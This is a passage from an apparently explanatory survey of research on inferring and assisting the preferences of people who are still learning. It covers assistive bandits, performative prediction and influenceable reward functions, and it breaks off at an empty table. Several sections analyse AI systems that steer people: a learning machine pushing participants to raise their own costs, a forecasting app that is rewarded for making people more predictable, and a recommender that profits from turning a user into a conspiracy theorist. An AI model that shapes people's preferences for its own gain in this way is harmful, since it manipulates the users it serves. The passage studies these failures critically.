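The calculation fails if people are still learning what they like. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, point out that most preference learning assumes people choose nearly optimally based on stationary preferences, and that people often violate this assumption. Suppose a person knows that coffee is always worth 0.5 to them. Tea is worth 1 on 80% of mornings and 0 on the rest, so it averages 0.8, but they have never tried it. They have tea on the first morning, with a 20% chance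 of a bad cup. If the cup is bad and they always choose the drink with the higher average so far, they drink coffee from then on, because tea stands at 0 and coffee at 0.5. After 100 mornings, an observer has seen 99 coffees and one tea. The observer would naturally conclude that the person much prefers coffee, and would become more confident of this with every further morning.

A learner's errors can reinforce themselves, whereas random slips would average out over time. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) describe how this happens with a recommender system in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*. If the system slightly favours one kind of item at first, the user gets to know mainly that kind and judges the others inaccurately. The user may then turn down the best item when it appears, and so never gain the experience that would correct the mistake.

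### Helping someone who is still learning

Chan and colleagues model this situation as a multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options whose average rewards the player doesn't know. The name comes from slot machines, and the options are called arms. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The person asks for an option, based on the options and rewards they have experienced so far.
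2. The assistant sees the request and chooses an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which option the assistant chose and experiences its reward. The assistant never sees the reward.

The aim is to keep regret low, where regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. The person and the assistant are consistent as a pair if their average regret per round goes to zero. An assistant that grants every request does exactly as well as the person would alone.

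If the person already knows the best option and only slips now and then, helping is easy. Suppose they ask for each option with a fixed probability, and for the best one most often. The assistant can then choose whichever option the person has requested most often so far. Chan and colleagues prove that the total expected regret never exceeds

Σᵢ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²

where μ* and f* are the average reward and request probability of the best option, μᵢ and fᵢ are those of option i, and the sum covers all the other options. If the person asks for tea 70% of the time and coffee 30% of the time, and tea is better by 0.3, the pair loses at most about 3.6 in total, however many mornings they play. No learner can manage this in every ordinary bandit problem, where regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds in some cases.

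The same counting rule can leave a learner stuck with the worse option. In the tea example, the person asks for tea on the first morning, has a bad cup, and asks for coffee on the second. The counts are now tied. Suppose the assistant settles ties in favour of the latest request and makes coffee. The person learns nothing new about tea, so they keep asking for coffee, and its lead grows every morning. This happens with a probability of at least 20% and adds 0.3 to the regret each morning, so the expected regret stays at 0.06 a morning or more. Chan and colleagues prove that a greedy learner, who always asks for the option with the best average so far, can get stuck in this way. In their proof, the learner chooses between one option of known value and one of unknown value. Once the learner asks for the known option and the assistant chooses it, neither ever switches.

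To avoid the trap, the assistant can schedule its own experiments. For example, it can alternate between making tea and coffee on mornings 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and otherwise make whatever the person has asked for most often. That uses 31 of the first 1,000 mornings and 1,000 of the first million, so the person keeps trying both drinks while the share of experiments falls to zero. The person's average for each drink approaches its true value, they come to ask for the better drink most often, and eventually it has the most requests overall. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of schedule makes the pair consistent if the person asks most often for the option with the best average to date.

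The condition is weak enough to cover many ways of learning, including some that would get stuck without help. But the theorem doesn't establish how long the process takes. A person who has asked for coffee 500 times must ask for tea 500 times before the count changes the assistant's choice. The model also leaves out any annoyance the person feels at asking for coffee and getting tea.

### Why a poor learner can be easy to help

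Chan and colleagues show that people who learn well alone do not always do best with an assistant. Their example is "win-stay, lose-shift", a rule for rewards that are either 1 or 0. The person asks for the same option again after a 1 and for a different one, picked at random, after a 0.

Alone, this person never settles on one drink. Suppose coffee is now good or bad with equal odds, and tea is still good 80% of the time. The person switches drinks after half of their coffees and a fifth of their teas, so in the long run they drink tea on 71% of mornings. Compared with always drinking tea, they lose about 0.086 a morning, however much experience they gain.

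The weakness becomes an advantage when the person has an assistant. If the assistant made tea yesterday, a request for tea today means yesterday's cup was good, and a request for coffee means it was bad. The assistant can infer exactly what the last reward was from each request, so it can run the best known bandit algorithm as if it had received the rewards itself. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the lowest regret possible for any single player. The assistant learns less from the requests of a more careful learner. After 20 good cups of tea, one bad cup hardly changes the average, so the person asks for tea again and the assistant can't tell that the last cup was bad.

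The person doesn't need a sensible policy. They could ask for the first option after every bad result and the second after every good one, using the requests only as a code. Like the person in the paperclip example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, they would do better by informing the assistant than by choosing well on their own. However, this perfect communication requires rewards to be either good or bad, because a request for one of two drinks can't convey a reward that takes many values.

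Chan and colleagues also put a lower limit on how much the requests must reveal. Suppose there are N options, each equally likely to be the best, and the assistant chooses a wrong one in round t with probability at most f(t). Then the person's requests up to that round must carry at least

(1 − f(t)) log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which option is best. With 1,024 films and an error rate of 5%, the requests must carry at least 8.5 of the 10 bits that it takes to single out one film. With four options, the minimum is 0.9 bits, and with two the formula gives no useful limit. The requests must also carry at least this much information about the rewards the person has experienced, since the person has no other source of knowledge about the options. So the assistant can't just keep choosing its best guess. It has to make sure that the person tries enough options to have something to report.

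### Tests with simulated learners

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated people, each following a simple bandit algorithm to choose among four options over 50 rounds. Each option paid 1 with a fixed probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise paid nothing. Picking at random would earn 15 less on average than always picking the best option. The assistant was a neural network with a memory of past rounds, and they trained it separately for each kind of simulated person.

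Over 100,000 simulated runs, a win-stay, lose-shift learner with an assistant had an average regret of 3.5. The best learner without help had a regret of 3.2 and used the Gittins index policy, which is optimal for a closely related problem in which later rewards count for less. In theory the assisted pair could have matched the best possible result, and the researchers attribute the gap to imperfect training. Across 12 learner variants, regret with help tended to be lower when the learner's first five requests carried more information about the best option (a correlation of −0.82).

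The assistant needs a reasonable model of how the person learns. The table shows how much total reward over the 50 rounds changed when Chan and colleagues added an assistant. An "epsilon-greedy" learner picks the option with the best average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. A Thompson sampling learner draws one set of beliefs at random and acts on it. An "upper credible limit" learner favours options that might turn out to be good, with some random noise, and researchers have used this model to describe how people play bandit games.

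| Person's actual rule | Assistant has the correct model | Assistant assumes epsilon-greedy | Assistant assumes the person already knows the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

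An assistant that assumed the person already knew the best option was worse than no help in four of the five cases. The exception was the rule meant to resemble human play, so the harm to real people could be smaller than in the other four cases. Assuming the wrong kind of learner was also risky. An assistant trained for Thompson sampling left the epsilon-greedy learner 2.18 worse off. But an assistant trained for epsilon-greedy helped all four learners that had room to improve.

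A separate test measured only inference. For three of the five learners, an observer who assumed that the learner already knew the best option gave the true rewards a lower probability density after seeing five choices than before seeing any. This never happened when the observer had the correct model of the learner.

In another version, the assistant moves first and either picks an option itself or lets the person pick. After training with someone still learning which option was best, it tried all the options evenly at first, which gave the person good estimates of each option's value. It then let the person choose for a while, and finally kept to the option they seemed to prefer. After training with someone who knew the best option from the start, it skipped the first stage.

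Chan and colleagues list the use of simple algorithms in place of people as a major limitation. A follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021), also simulated the person but added a more human bias, giving too much weight to losses and rare events. The assistant knew the exact form of this bias and tried to correct for it. When the riskier option was better, the average return over 300 rounds rose only from 82.0 to 84.1, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). An unbiased learner earned 100.4. When the safer option was better, correcting the bias lowered the return from 161.4 to 159.2, because the person's caution had been useful.

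### What a change in behaviour reveals

A learner can sometimes reveal more about their preferences than an expert. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example with two buttons, one that usually delivers an apple and one that usually delivers a banana. If the buttons are reliable, an expert who prefers apples will mostly press the apple button, which makes the preference clear. But if each button delivers either fruit half the time, the expert has no reason to favour one, so their presses don't reveal which fruit they prefer.

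A learner who doesn't know how the buttons work starts with a random press. If an apple comes out, a learner who likes apples will tend to press the same button again, and one who prefers bananas will tend to switch. An observer who sees the fruit can infer the preference from this reaction, however unreliable the buttons are. When the buttons don't affect which fruit comes out, reacting is a mistake, but the reaction still depends on what the learner likes.

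Giles and Chan then built a small decision problem with four possible reward functions that all lead to the same expert behaviour, so watching an expert gave no information about which one was correct. An observer watching a simulated learner, who mostly chose the actions that looked best, became nearly certain of the right reward function within 500 attempts. In randomly generated problems, each attempt by a learner revealed less than an attempt by an expert, but the whole series revealed more, because the learner reacts to many different outcomes while the expert keeps showing the same near-optimal behaviour.

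The advantage depends on the task and on how noisy the choices are. On a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions, the learner revealed more than the expert when choices were noisy (β = 2) and less when they were reliable (β = 10).

The observer also has to know that the person is learning. In the noisy version of the grid task, an observer who mistook a learner for an expert gave the true reward function a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 attempts. Mistakes about the details of the learning rule mattered much less. The observer could be well off on the parameter that sets how far the learner relies on actual results instead of its own estimates, and still reach a probability of 20% or more. The mistaken observer's inferences were worst for the earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of letting people get used to a task before recording their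 choices. But if the observer can model the learning, discarding those attempts may waste useful evidence. All the learners in this study were simulated too.

### How much an observer can recover

Stuart Russell asked in 1998 whether one could work out an agent's reward function by watching it "during, rather than after, learning". *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) answers this for bandits when the observer sees the choices but not the rewards. Suppose a learner tries all the options in turn and drops one as soon as it is clearly worse than another. If the gap between two options is half as large, the learner needs about four times as many tries to notice it. The observer can therefore estimate how much worse an option is from when the learner drops it. An expert's choices wouldn't reveal this, because an expert picks the best option from the start.

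How much a learner explores limits how precisely an observer can estimate the rewards of its options. Guo and colleagues prove that if the learner tries an inferior option n times on average, the error in the estimate of that option's reward can't in general shrink faster than 1/√n. Some of the best bandit algorithms try an inferior option only about log T times in T rounds. For such a learner, halving the error means raising T to the fourth power, for example from 100 rounds to 100 million. A learner who explores more loses more reward, but makes the rewards much easier to estimate.

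Exploration on a fixed timetable doesn't reveal how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Someone might try every drink equally often for a month, whatever the results, and then keep to the one they liked best. Their choices show which drink they preferred, but not by how much. The estimates of Guo and colleagues work because the observer knows which algorithm the learner uses, and an observer rarely knows this about a person.

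*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can recover with weaker assumptions. If the observer knows only that the learner's average regret goes to zero, it can in general recover only the best action. The proof uses a learner who always chooses coffee. This learner has no regret whether they like only coffee or like all drinks equally, so no observer can distinguish the two cases. An observer can easily find the best action, however, by always predicting the learner's previous choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does. An assistant that knows only the best action can keep making coffee, but it doesn't know what to make if the coffee runs out.

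The observer can recover much more if the learner's choices approach the Boltzmann model. It can then convert the share of each choice so far into rewards, as in the example with coffee on 73% of mornings. Early mistakes matter less as the learner's estimates improve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total error grows as √T, the observer's total error grows at about the same rate, so its average error goes to zero. The result extends to problems with several states.

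This works because a Boltzmann learner never stops choosing inferior options, even after learning their true values, so the observer keeps receiving evidence about them. It also requires the observer to know β. Rare choices magnify errors, and if some option is chosen only 1% of the time, the bound multiplies an error in the choice shares by up to 100. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning. Their results cover an observer who only watches, leaving open what the observer could gain by acting through the learner, as the assistant does in the assistive bandit.

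An observer can also try to recover what the learner currently believes instead of what is true. These differ for the person who had one bad cup of tea, and the belief explains their behaviour. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) studies learners who choose at random, with probabilities that depend on how good each option seems and how uncertain the learner is about it. If the observer knows these probabilities and how uncertain the learner was at the start, it can calculate the gaps between the learner's estimates exactly.

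Inferring a learner's beliefs from their choices becomes harder as they settle on one option. Suppose a learner has tried coffee and tea three times each and is equally uncertain about both. In one version of the model, if they now choose coffee with probability 0.70, they believe it is better by about 0.52. A probability of 0.72 would mean about 0.58, so a small measurement error does little harm. But probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 correspond to gaps of about 1.9 and 2.3, so an error of the same size matters much more. Petriconi and colleagues therefore limit their method to rounds in which the learner is still exploring.

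The observer must also estimate the probabilities from the learner's choices. In their simulations, Petriconi and colleagues had the learner make 500 to 2,000 choices between updates, so that the probabilities stayed fixed long enough to measure. Few people would make even 500 choices before reconsidering what they like. The researchers suggest that using the continuity between one round and the next could reduce the need for such batches.

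### Recommending to someone who is still learning

Recommender systems face a version of this problem in which they influence what the user tries but rarely find out how much the user enjoyed it. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who accepts any recommendation unless another option already seems clearly better. The system sees only whether the user accepts.

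The system can still find the best option, but slowly. To be wrong with probability at most δ, it needs a number of interactions proportional to 1/δ in the standard case, while a system that saw the rewards would need a number proportional to log(1/δ). Cutting the risk of error from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes ten times as many interactions instead of one and a half times as many. The difference arises because the user can reject the best option after early bad luck, so the system has to wait until the user has enough experience for a rejection to be trustworthy.

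In Yao and colleagues' 2022 model, the system offers the user two items at a time and sees which one they pick. The user can follow almost any learning rule, as long as their estimates of an item improve with experience of similar items. A number γ between 0 and ½ measures how slowly the user learns and how erratically they explore. Over T rounds, the system's regret grows as T^(½ + γ), leaving out logarithmic factors and the number of item features. After a million rounds, this is 1,000 for a fast learner with γ near 0 and about 32,000 for γ = ¼. When γ is below ½, the average regret per round shrinks over time, so the system can learn from a user who is still learning. At γ = ½, the user's estimates may never converge, and regret grows in proportion to T, so the average doesn't shrink.

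### Evidence from real people

Experiments with people have tested some of these ideas. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) uses records of people's early attempts at a task to fit a model of how each new observation changes a person's beliefs. The method assumes that every action is nearly optimal given those beliefs, but it doesn't assume a particular learning rule. A robot can then plan its movements to change what the person observes, and so what they learn.

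Tian and colleagues tried this with people steering a seven-jointed robot arm, and found that it could help them become better operators. This is evidence that a model of human learning fitted to behaviour can be useful in practice. But the participants were learning how the arm moved, and the researchers tested learning about preferences and goals only in simulation.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent that asked them ten questions about features such as price, neckline and material. For each question, participants could answer, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten directly, although 28% said they were very familiar with sweaters. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.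 They also differed in which questions they found hard, so an agent can't rely on one fixed list of features that need explaining.

The researchers then built a shopping test with simulated users who can't answer some questions until the agent has shown them examples or explained the feature. The agent had up to five turns to talk with the user before recommending five items, and it succeeded only if the user then picked the right one. None of the five language models tested succeeded more than 56% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but it and the user succeeded only 27.6% of the time when the user had to work out those preferences in conversation. These scores depend on how realistic the simulated users are, and Saracay and colleagues note that real preferences may form less neatly and change again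 later.

The sweater study counted a preference as formed if the participant typed any answer. It didn't test whether people would have stood by their answers after wearing the sweater, or whether different examples would have led them to want something else.

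## When the machine's policy changes people's choices, feedback and preferences

An assistant that shows a shopper five sweaters may learn what the shopper likes, but it may also change what the shopper likes. People can respond to a machine by choosing differently while keeping the same goal, by rating the same action differently as the machine improves, or by coming to want something else. Game theory predicts changed choices fairly well, and some learning rules can cope with changing ratings. Changes in what people want are harder to handle, because it is then unclear what the machine should aim for.

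### Steering people who respond optimally

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) tested how people play against a learning machine in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*. Each participant moved a mouse or touched a screen to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height was the participant's cost, which depended on their position h and on a number m that the machine chose and the screen didn't show. The machine had a different cost to minimise:

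½m² − hm + h²

This equals ½(m − h)² + ½h². The machine therefore does best by matching any given h, but its best outcome overall is for both numbers to be zero.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the person's cost is h² + 2h − 4m + 1, which is not the function from the experiments. If m stays where it is, the person does best at h = −1. If m always follows h, the person's cost becomes (h − 1)², so they do best at h = 1. The game then has these outcomes:

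| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −1 | −1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, with the person leading | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the three experiments used a different learning rule for the machine and a new group of 20 people. In the first, the machine used gradient descent, moving m a fraction α of the way towards h at each step. Chasnov and colleagues tried seven values of α, twice each, in random order. Play settled near the Nash equilibrium when the machine adapted slowly or not at all, but when it adapted fastest, play moved close to the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person leading, which was better for the person than the Nash equilibrium.

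The machine's speed matters because it changes what people can see. When the machine is slow, someone who moves the mouse sees only the effect of their own move. When it is fast, the bar also shows the effect of the machine's response, so people can find the position that is best after that response. Chasnov and colleagues point out that two gradient learners would not behave this way, because changing their speeds doesn't change the points where both can come to rest.

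In the second experiment, the machine chose m by a linear rule, a multiple of h plus a constant. It played trials in pairs with different constants and compared the person's positions to estimate how the person responded to m. It then switched to the rule that would be best if the person kept responding that way. People adjusted to each new rule, and the machine estimated their response again. The two sides' rules moved towards an equilibrium in which each side is right about how the other responds, although the shift in their positions was not statistically significant. Modelling people more accurately raised the machine's costs and lowered theirs.

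The machine in the third experiment adjusted its policy without modeling people. It played pairs of trials with slightly different multiples of h, compared its costs, and moved the multiple in the direction that lowered them. In the simplified game, if the machine sets m = Lh, the person does best at h = 2L − 1. Lowering L from 1 to 0.9 moves the person's choice from 1 to 0.8 and reduces the machine's cost from 0.5 to about 0.32. The machine therefore keeps lowering L until it reaches ½, where the person chooses 0 and the machine's cost is lowest. The person's cost has risen from 0 to 1, even though they responded optimally to every value of L.

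Real participants' positions also moved away from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards the machine's optimum. By the end, the machine's costs were not statistically distinguishable from the lowest possible, although its final rules still differed from the predicted ones. The machine needed only its own cost and the person's actions, so a machine can steer people without a model of what they want.

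These results also complicate inverse reinforcement learning. In the simplified game, the same person settles at −1, 1 or 0 depending on how the machine learns. An observer who ignored the machine's learning rule would infer three different goals, even though the person's cost function is the same in each case.

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the first experiment with more dimensions in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*. Thirty people played each version, trying to keep a circle small in 25-second trials. Faster adaptation again moved play from the Nash equilibrium towards the Stackelberg equilibrium. Another 30 people then played with a map of shaded dots around the cursor, which showed the cost of nearby positions if the machine's action stayed the same. The map shifted play back towards the Nash equilibrium, and at a middle adaptation speed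 it increased people's costs. Like external regret, the map held the partner's behaviour fixed, so it led people towards moves that stopped being good once the machine responded.

In all these experiments, the researchers assigned people their costs and displayed those costs continuously. Outside the laboratory, people often can't see how well they are doing, and they may notice that a machine is steering them and resist. Chasnov and colleagues note that a person could counter the machine by reasoning about its learning rule, but they didn't observe anyone doing so.

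### Why ratings are not a fixed reward

Many systems learn from a person's ratings instead of a programmed reward. If a rating depended only on the situation and the action, it would be an ordinary reward, and the convergence theorem for Q-learning could apply. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether ratings work this way, using a virtual dog. Participants trained the dog to reach a goal on a grid as fast as possible without crossing the green cells. They rated every step from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

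The researchers told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog avoided the green cells but took a longer route than necessary. Participants rated the first step of that round as follows.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (crossed the green cells) | 9.8 | 24 |
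| Alright (took the same long route) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (took the shortest safe route) | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was identical in all three groups, but people tended to reward it if the dog had behaved badly before and punish it otherwise. Feedback did not differ statistically significantly between the other two groups.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's ratings approximate the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the learner usually does:

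A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then following the learner's current policy, and V(s) is the value of following that policy from the start. Suppose an assistant can make weak, decent or excellent coffee, worth 1, 2 and 3 to the person. A decent cup earns a rating of about +1 while the assistant nearly always makes weak coffee, but about −1 once it nearly always makes excellent coffee. The rating for excellent coffee falls from +2 towards 0 as the assistant makes it more often, so the person can stop rating when the assistant has learned.

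A learner that treats such ratings as a fixed reward can unlearn good behaviour. Suppose the assistant averages its ratings for each kind of coffee and makes the one with the highest average. It moves from weak to decent coffee, which earns +1 for the first cup and 0 for the next four, an average of 0.2. It then tries excellent coffee. The first cup also earns +1, because the person now expects decent coffee, and later cups earn 0. After six excellent cups the average is 0.17, so the assistant goes back to decent coffee, although the person's tastes have not changed.

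MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure in a robot that used TAMER, a method that treats ratings as examples of a fixed reward function. They used many rapid rewards to train the robot to stay still when it saw a ball and drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. They gave it one more reward for staying still, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier bursts of rewards, so it lowered the robot's reward estimate for staying still below its estimate for moving.

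Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), doesn't store ratings as estimates. After each rating f, it adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of the rated action, and ∇π(a | s) is the change in θ that would raise this probability fastest. Any positive rating therefore makes the action more likely. Dividing by the probability corrects for how often the learner takes each action. If the ratings equal the advantage, the average update is in the direction that most increases the learner's expected reward, and the policy converges to a local optimum. Subtracting V(s) from every rating doesn't change the average direction, because the action probabilities always add up to 1 and can't all rise together.

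COACH taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. But one of the researchers did the training, so this is weak evidence of how well ordinary users would do. COACH's convergence proof assumes that people rate behaviour by its advantage, which the dog experiment only partly supports. When the dog's behaviour was alright before and stayed alright, the advantage was zero, but the mean rating was −18.3. People may have been punishing the lack of progress. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a variant of COACH under the same assumption about ratings.

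It is also unclear how fast a reward signal can change before it destabilises the learner. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods in which the signal changes during training, and calls this question unresolved.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Predictions can also change the behaviour they are meant to predict. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions "performative" in *Performative Prediction*. A common response is to retrain the model on the latest data, but the new model changes people's behaviour again.

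Suppose an assistant brews θ cups of coffee a day, and the person gets used to it and comes to want 1 + εθ cups a day. At the end of each month, the assistant sets θ to the number of cups a day the person wanted that month. The table shows what happens if θ starts at zero.

| Retraining round | θ with ε = 0.5 | θ with ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
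| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 25.96 |

With ε = 0.5, the assistant converges to two cups, and a person who is used to two cups wants two. With ε = 1.2, the person's demand grows by more than a cup for every extra cup the assistant brews, so the assistant still brews too few cups after every retraining. A real person's demand would stop growing at some point, but nothing in the retraining would cause it to stop.

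Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for convergence. It depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. The loss measures the model's prediction error.
- The strong convexity μ is the least curvature the loss can have, so it measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum.

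Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < μ / β

To see why, suppose two models differ by one unit. The data they produce differ by at most ε, so the slopes of the loss on the two sets of data differ by at most βε. Because the loss's curvature is at least μ, its minimum moves by at most βε/μ. If βε/μ is less than 1, retraining is a contraction, like the Bellman operator for a fixed partner, so it converges. For the squared error in the coffee example, β and μ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1.

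If people respond abruptly, there may be no stable model. Suppose drivers take a road when an app puts the risk of congestion below one half, and avoid it otherwise. A low forecast fills the road, so retraining raises the forecast to 1. Drivers then avoid the road, and retraining lowers the forecast to 0. The forecasts keep alternating, much as best replies cycle in matching pennies.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the guarantee disappears if any of its three assumptions fails. Other conditions can also guarantee convergence. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) changes the assumption about how the data respond and proves convergence even for losses that aren't convex. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining tolerates a higher sensitivity if the data respond only in part. Suppose the assistant serves a whole office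 and brews the same amount for everyone. If half the staff always want one cup and the other half want 1 + 1.2θ, the average is 1 + 0.6θ, and retraining converges to 2.5 cups each.

The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data. In policy regret terms, it treats people as a partner with a fixed response rule who reacts only to the current policy. If people take time to adjust, the timing of retraining matters too. *Deep mechanism design*, a paper on using machine learning to design social and economic rules, warns that when the designer and the people affected adapt at similar speeds, the rules always fit how people used to behave. One remedy is to let people adapt fully to each set of rules before changing it.

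### Why a stable model may not be the best one

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. It is optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it would itself produce. In the coffee example with ε = 0.5, predicting two cups is both stable and optimal because the prediction is exactly right. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ.

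To put their example in terms of breakfast, suppose a person left alone would choose coffee on 70% of weekday mornings and 30% of weekend mornings. An app forecasts a probability of ½ + θ for weekdays and ½ − θ for weekends. The forecasts shift the person's actual probabilities to 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. The only stable value is θ = 0.25, where the app forecasts coffee on 75% of weekdays and the person chooses it that often. The average squared error of the forecasts is then 0.1875.

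The app's average squared error is lowest at θ = ⅓. The app then forecasts 83%, while the person chooses coffee on only 77% of weekdays. The error still falls to 0.183, because the exaggerated forecast makes the person's choices more one-sided and so easier to predict. An app that finds this optimum has an incentive to make people more predictable, while one that just keeps retraining would end up with forecasts that match how often the person chooses coffee.

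Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models can't be far apart if the data depend only weakly on the model. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/μ, where L is how fast the loss can change with the data, ε is how strongly the data distribution responds to changes in the model, and μ is the strong convexity of the loss.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends these ideas to sequences of decisions. In its model, the rewards and transitions of an MDP both depend on the learner's policy. A policy is stable if it is optimal in the MDP it creates. It is performatively optimal if it earns at least as much in that MDP as any other policy would earn in the MDP that the other policy creates.

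Their example has one state and two actions, which we can call tea and coffee. If an assistant makes tea with probability θ, tea earns a reward of ½ − εθ and coffee earns ½ + εθ. Having tea now and then makes coffee more welcome. With ε = 0.2 and θ = ¼, tea earns 0.45, coffee earns 0.55, and the average reward is 0.525. But a learner that treats these rewards as fixed will stop making tea because coffee earns more. Coffee's reward then falls to 0.5, and the assistant keeps making only coffee because tea earns no more.

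Repeated retraining may not settle in an MDP of this kind. Mandal and colleagues make it converge by adding a penalty that encourages the learner to spread its visits over all states and actions. The weight on this penalty must exceed

12S^(3/2)(2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and εᵣ and εₚ measure how strongly the rewards and transitions react to the policy. With two states, γ = 0.9, εᵣ = 0.01 and fixed transitions, the weight must be about 6,800. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner's total discounted reward is at most 10, so the penalty would almost completely determine what it does. The formula covers the worst case, and smaller penalties may be enough in practice.

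*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) proves a similar result for environments that react to a new policy gradually. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all earlier retraining methods aim for stable policies, which can be worse than the best available policy. The paper gives a method that converges to a performatively optimal policy. But when the environment includes people, a better optimiser helps only if the reward measures something they would still endorse after the policy has changed them.

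### Preferences as part of the state

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* as a dynamic-reward MDP, a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. As in an assistance game, each θ in Θ gives a reward function R_θ. But here θ can change, and the transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) specifies how the machine's action affects both the world and the person. They let θ include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so the model covers both someone who discovers that they like tea and someone who comes to like it because of an advertisement.

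In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values being shown them at +100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original views. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to him in either case. Over ten steps, the two simplest policies compare as follows.

| Who judges the ten steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
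|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bob with the views he has at each step | 800 | 0 |

The best policy differs between the first two rows, and Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous. The third row adds up the rewards Bob would report at the time, which is roughly what a recommender system does when it maximises clicks over a long period. If the system changes Bob, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each of the other nine. Changing him therefore raises the total whenever there are more than two steps.

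Making the second reward smaller only delays this. If Bob the conspiracy theorist valued the material at 5, the system would break even after 21 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove this generally for problems with two sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. A system that maximises reward as the person experiences it will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and can give the changed person a higher average reward than the original person.

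Adding the learner's last move to the state made playing against tit-for-tat an ordinary decision problem. Adding Bob's preferences to the state lets the system predict how they will change, but the mathematics still doesn't determine whether to judge the result by his earlier or later preferences. Suppose the −100 is how a child feels about the first piano lesson, and the +100 is how the same child feels about lessons after coming to love music. The numbers are the same as Bob's, but many people would now approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make influence seem desirable.

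### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose preferences count, and test them on two more examples. In the first, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life, with a reward of −10 per step. In the second, a recommender can offer clickbait, which users enjoy at first but which makes them lose trust in later recommendations.

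| Objective | Whose preferences count | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
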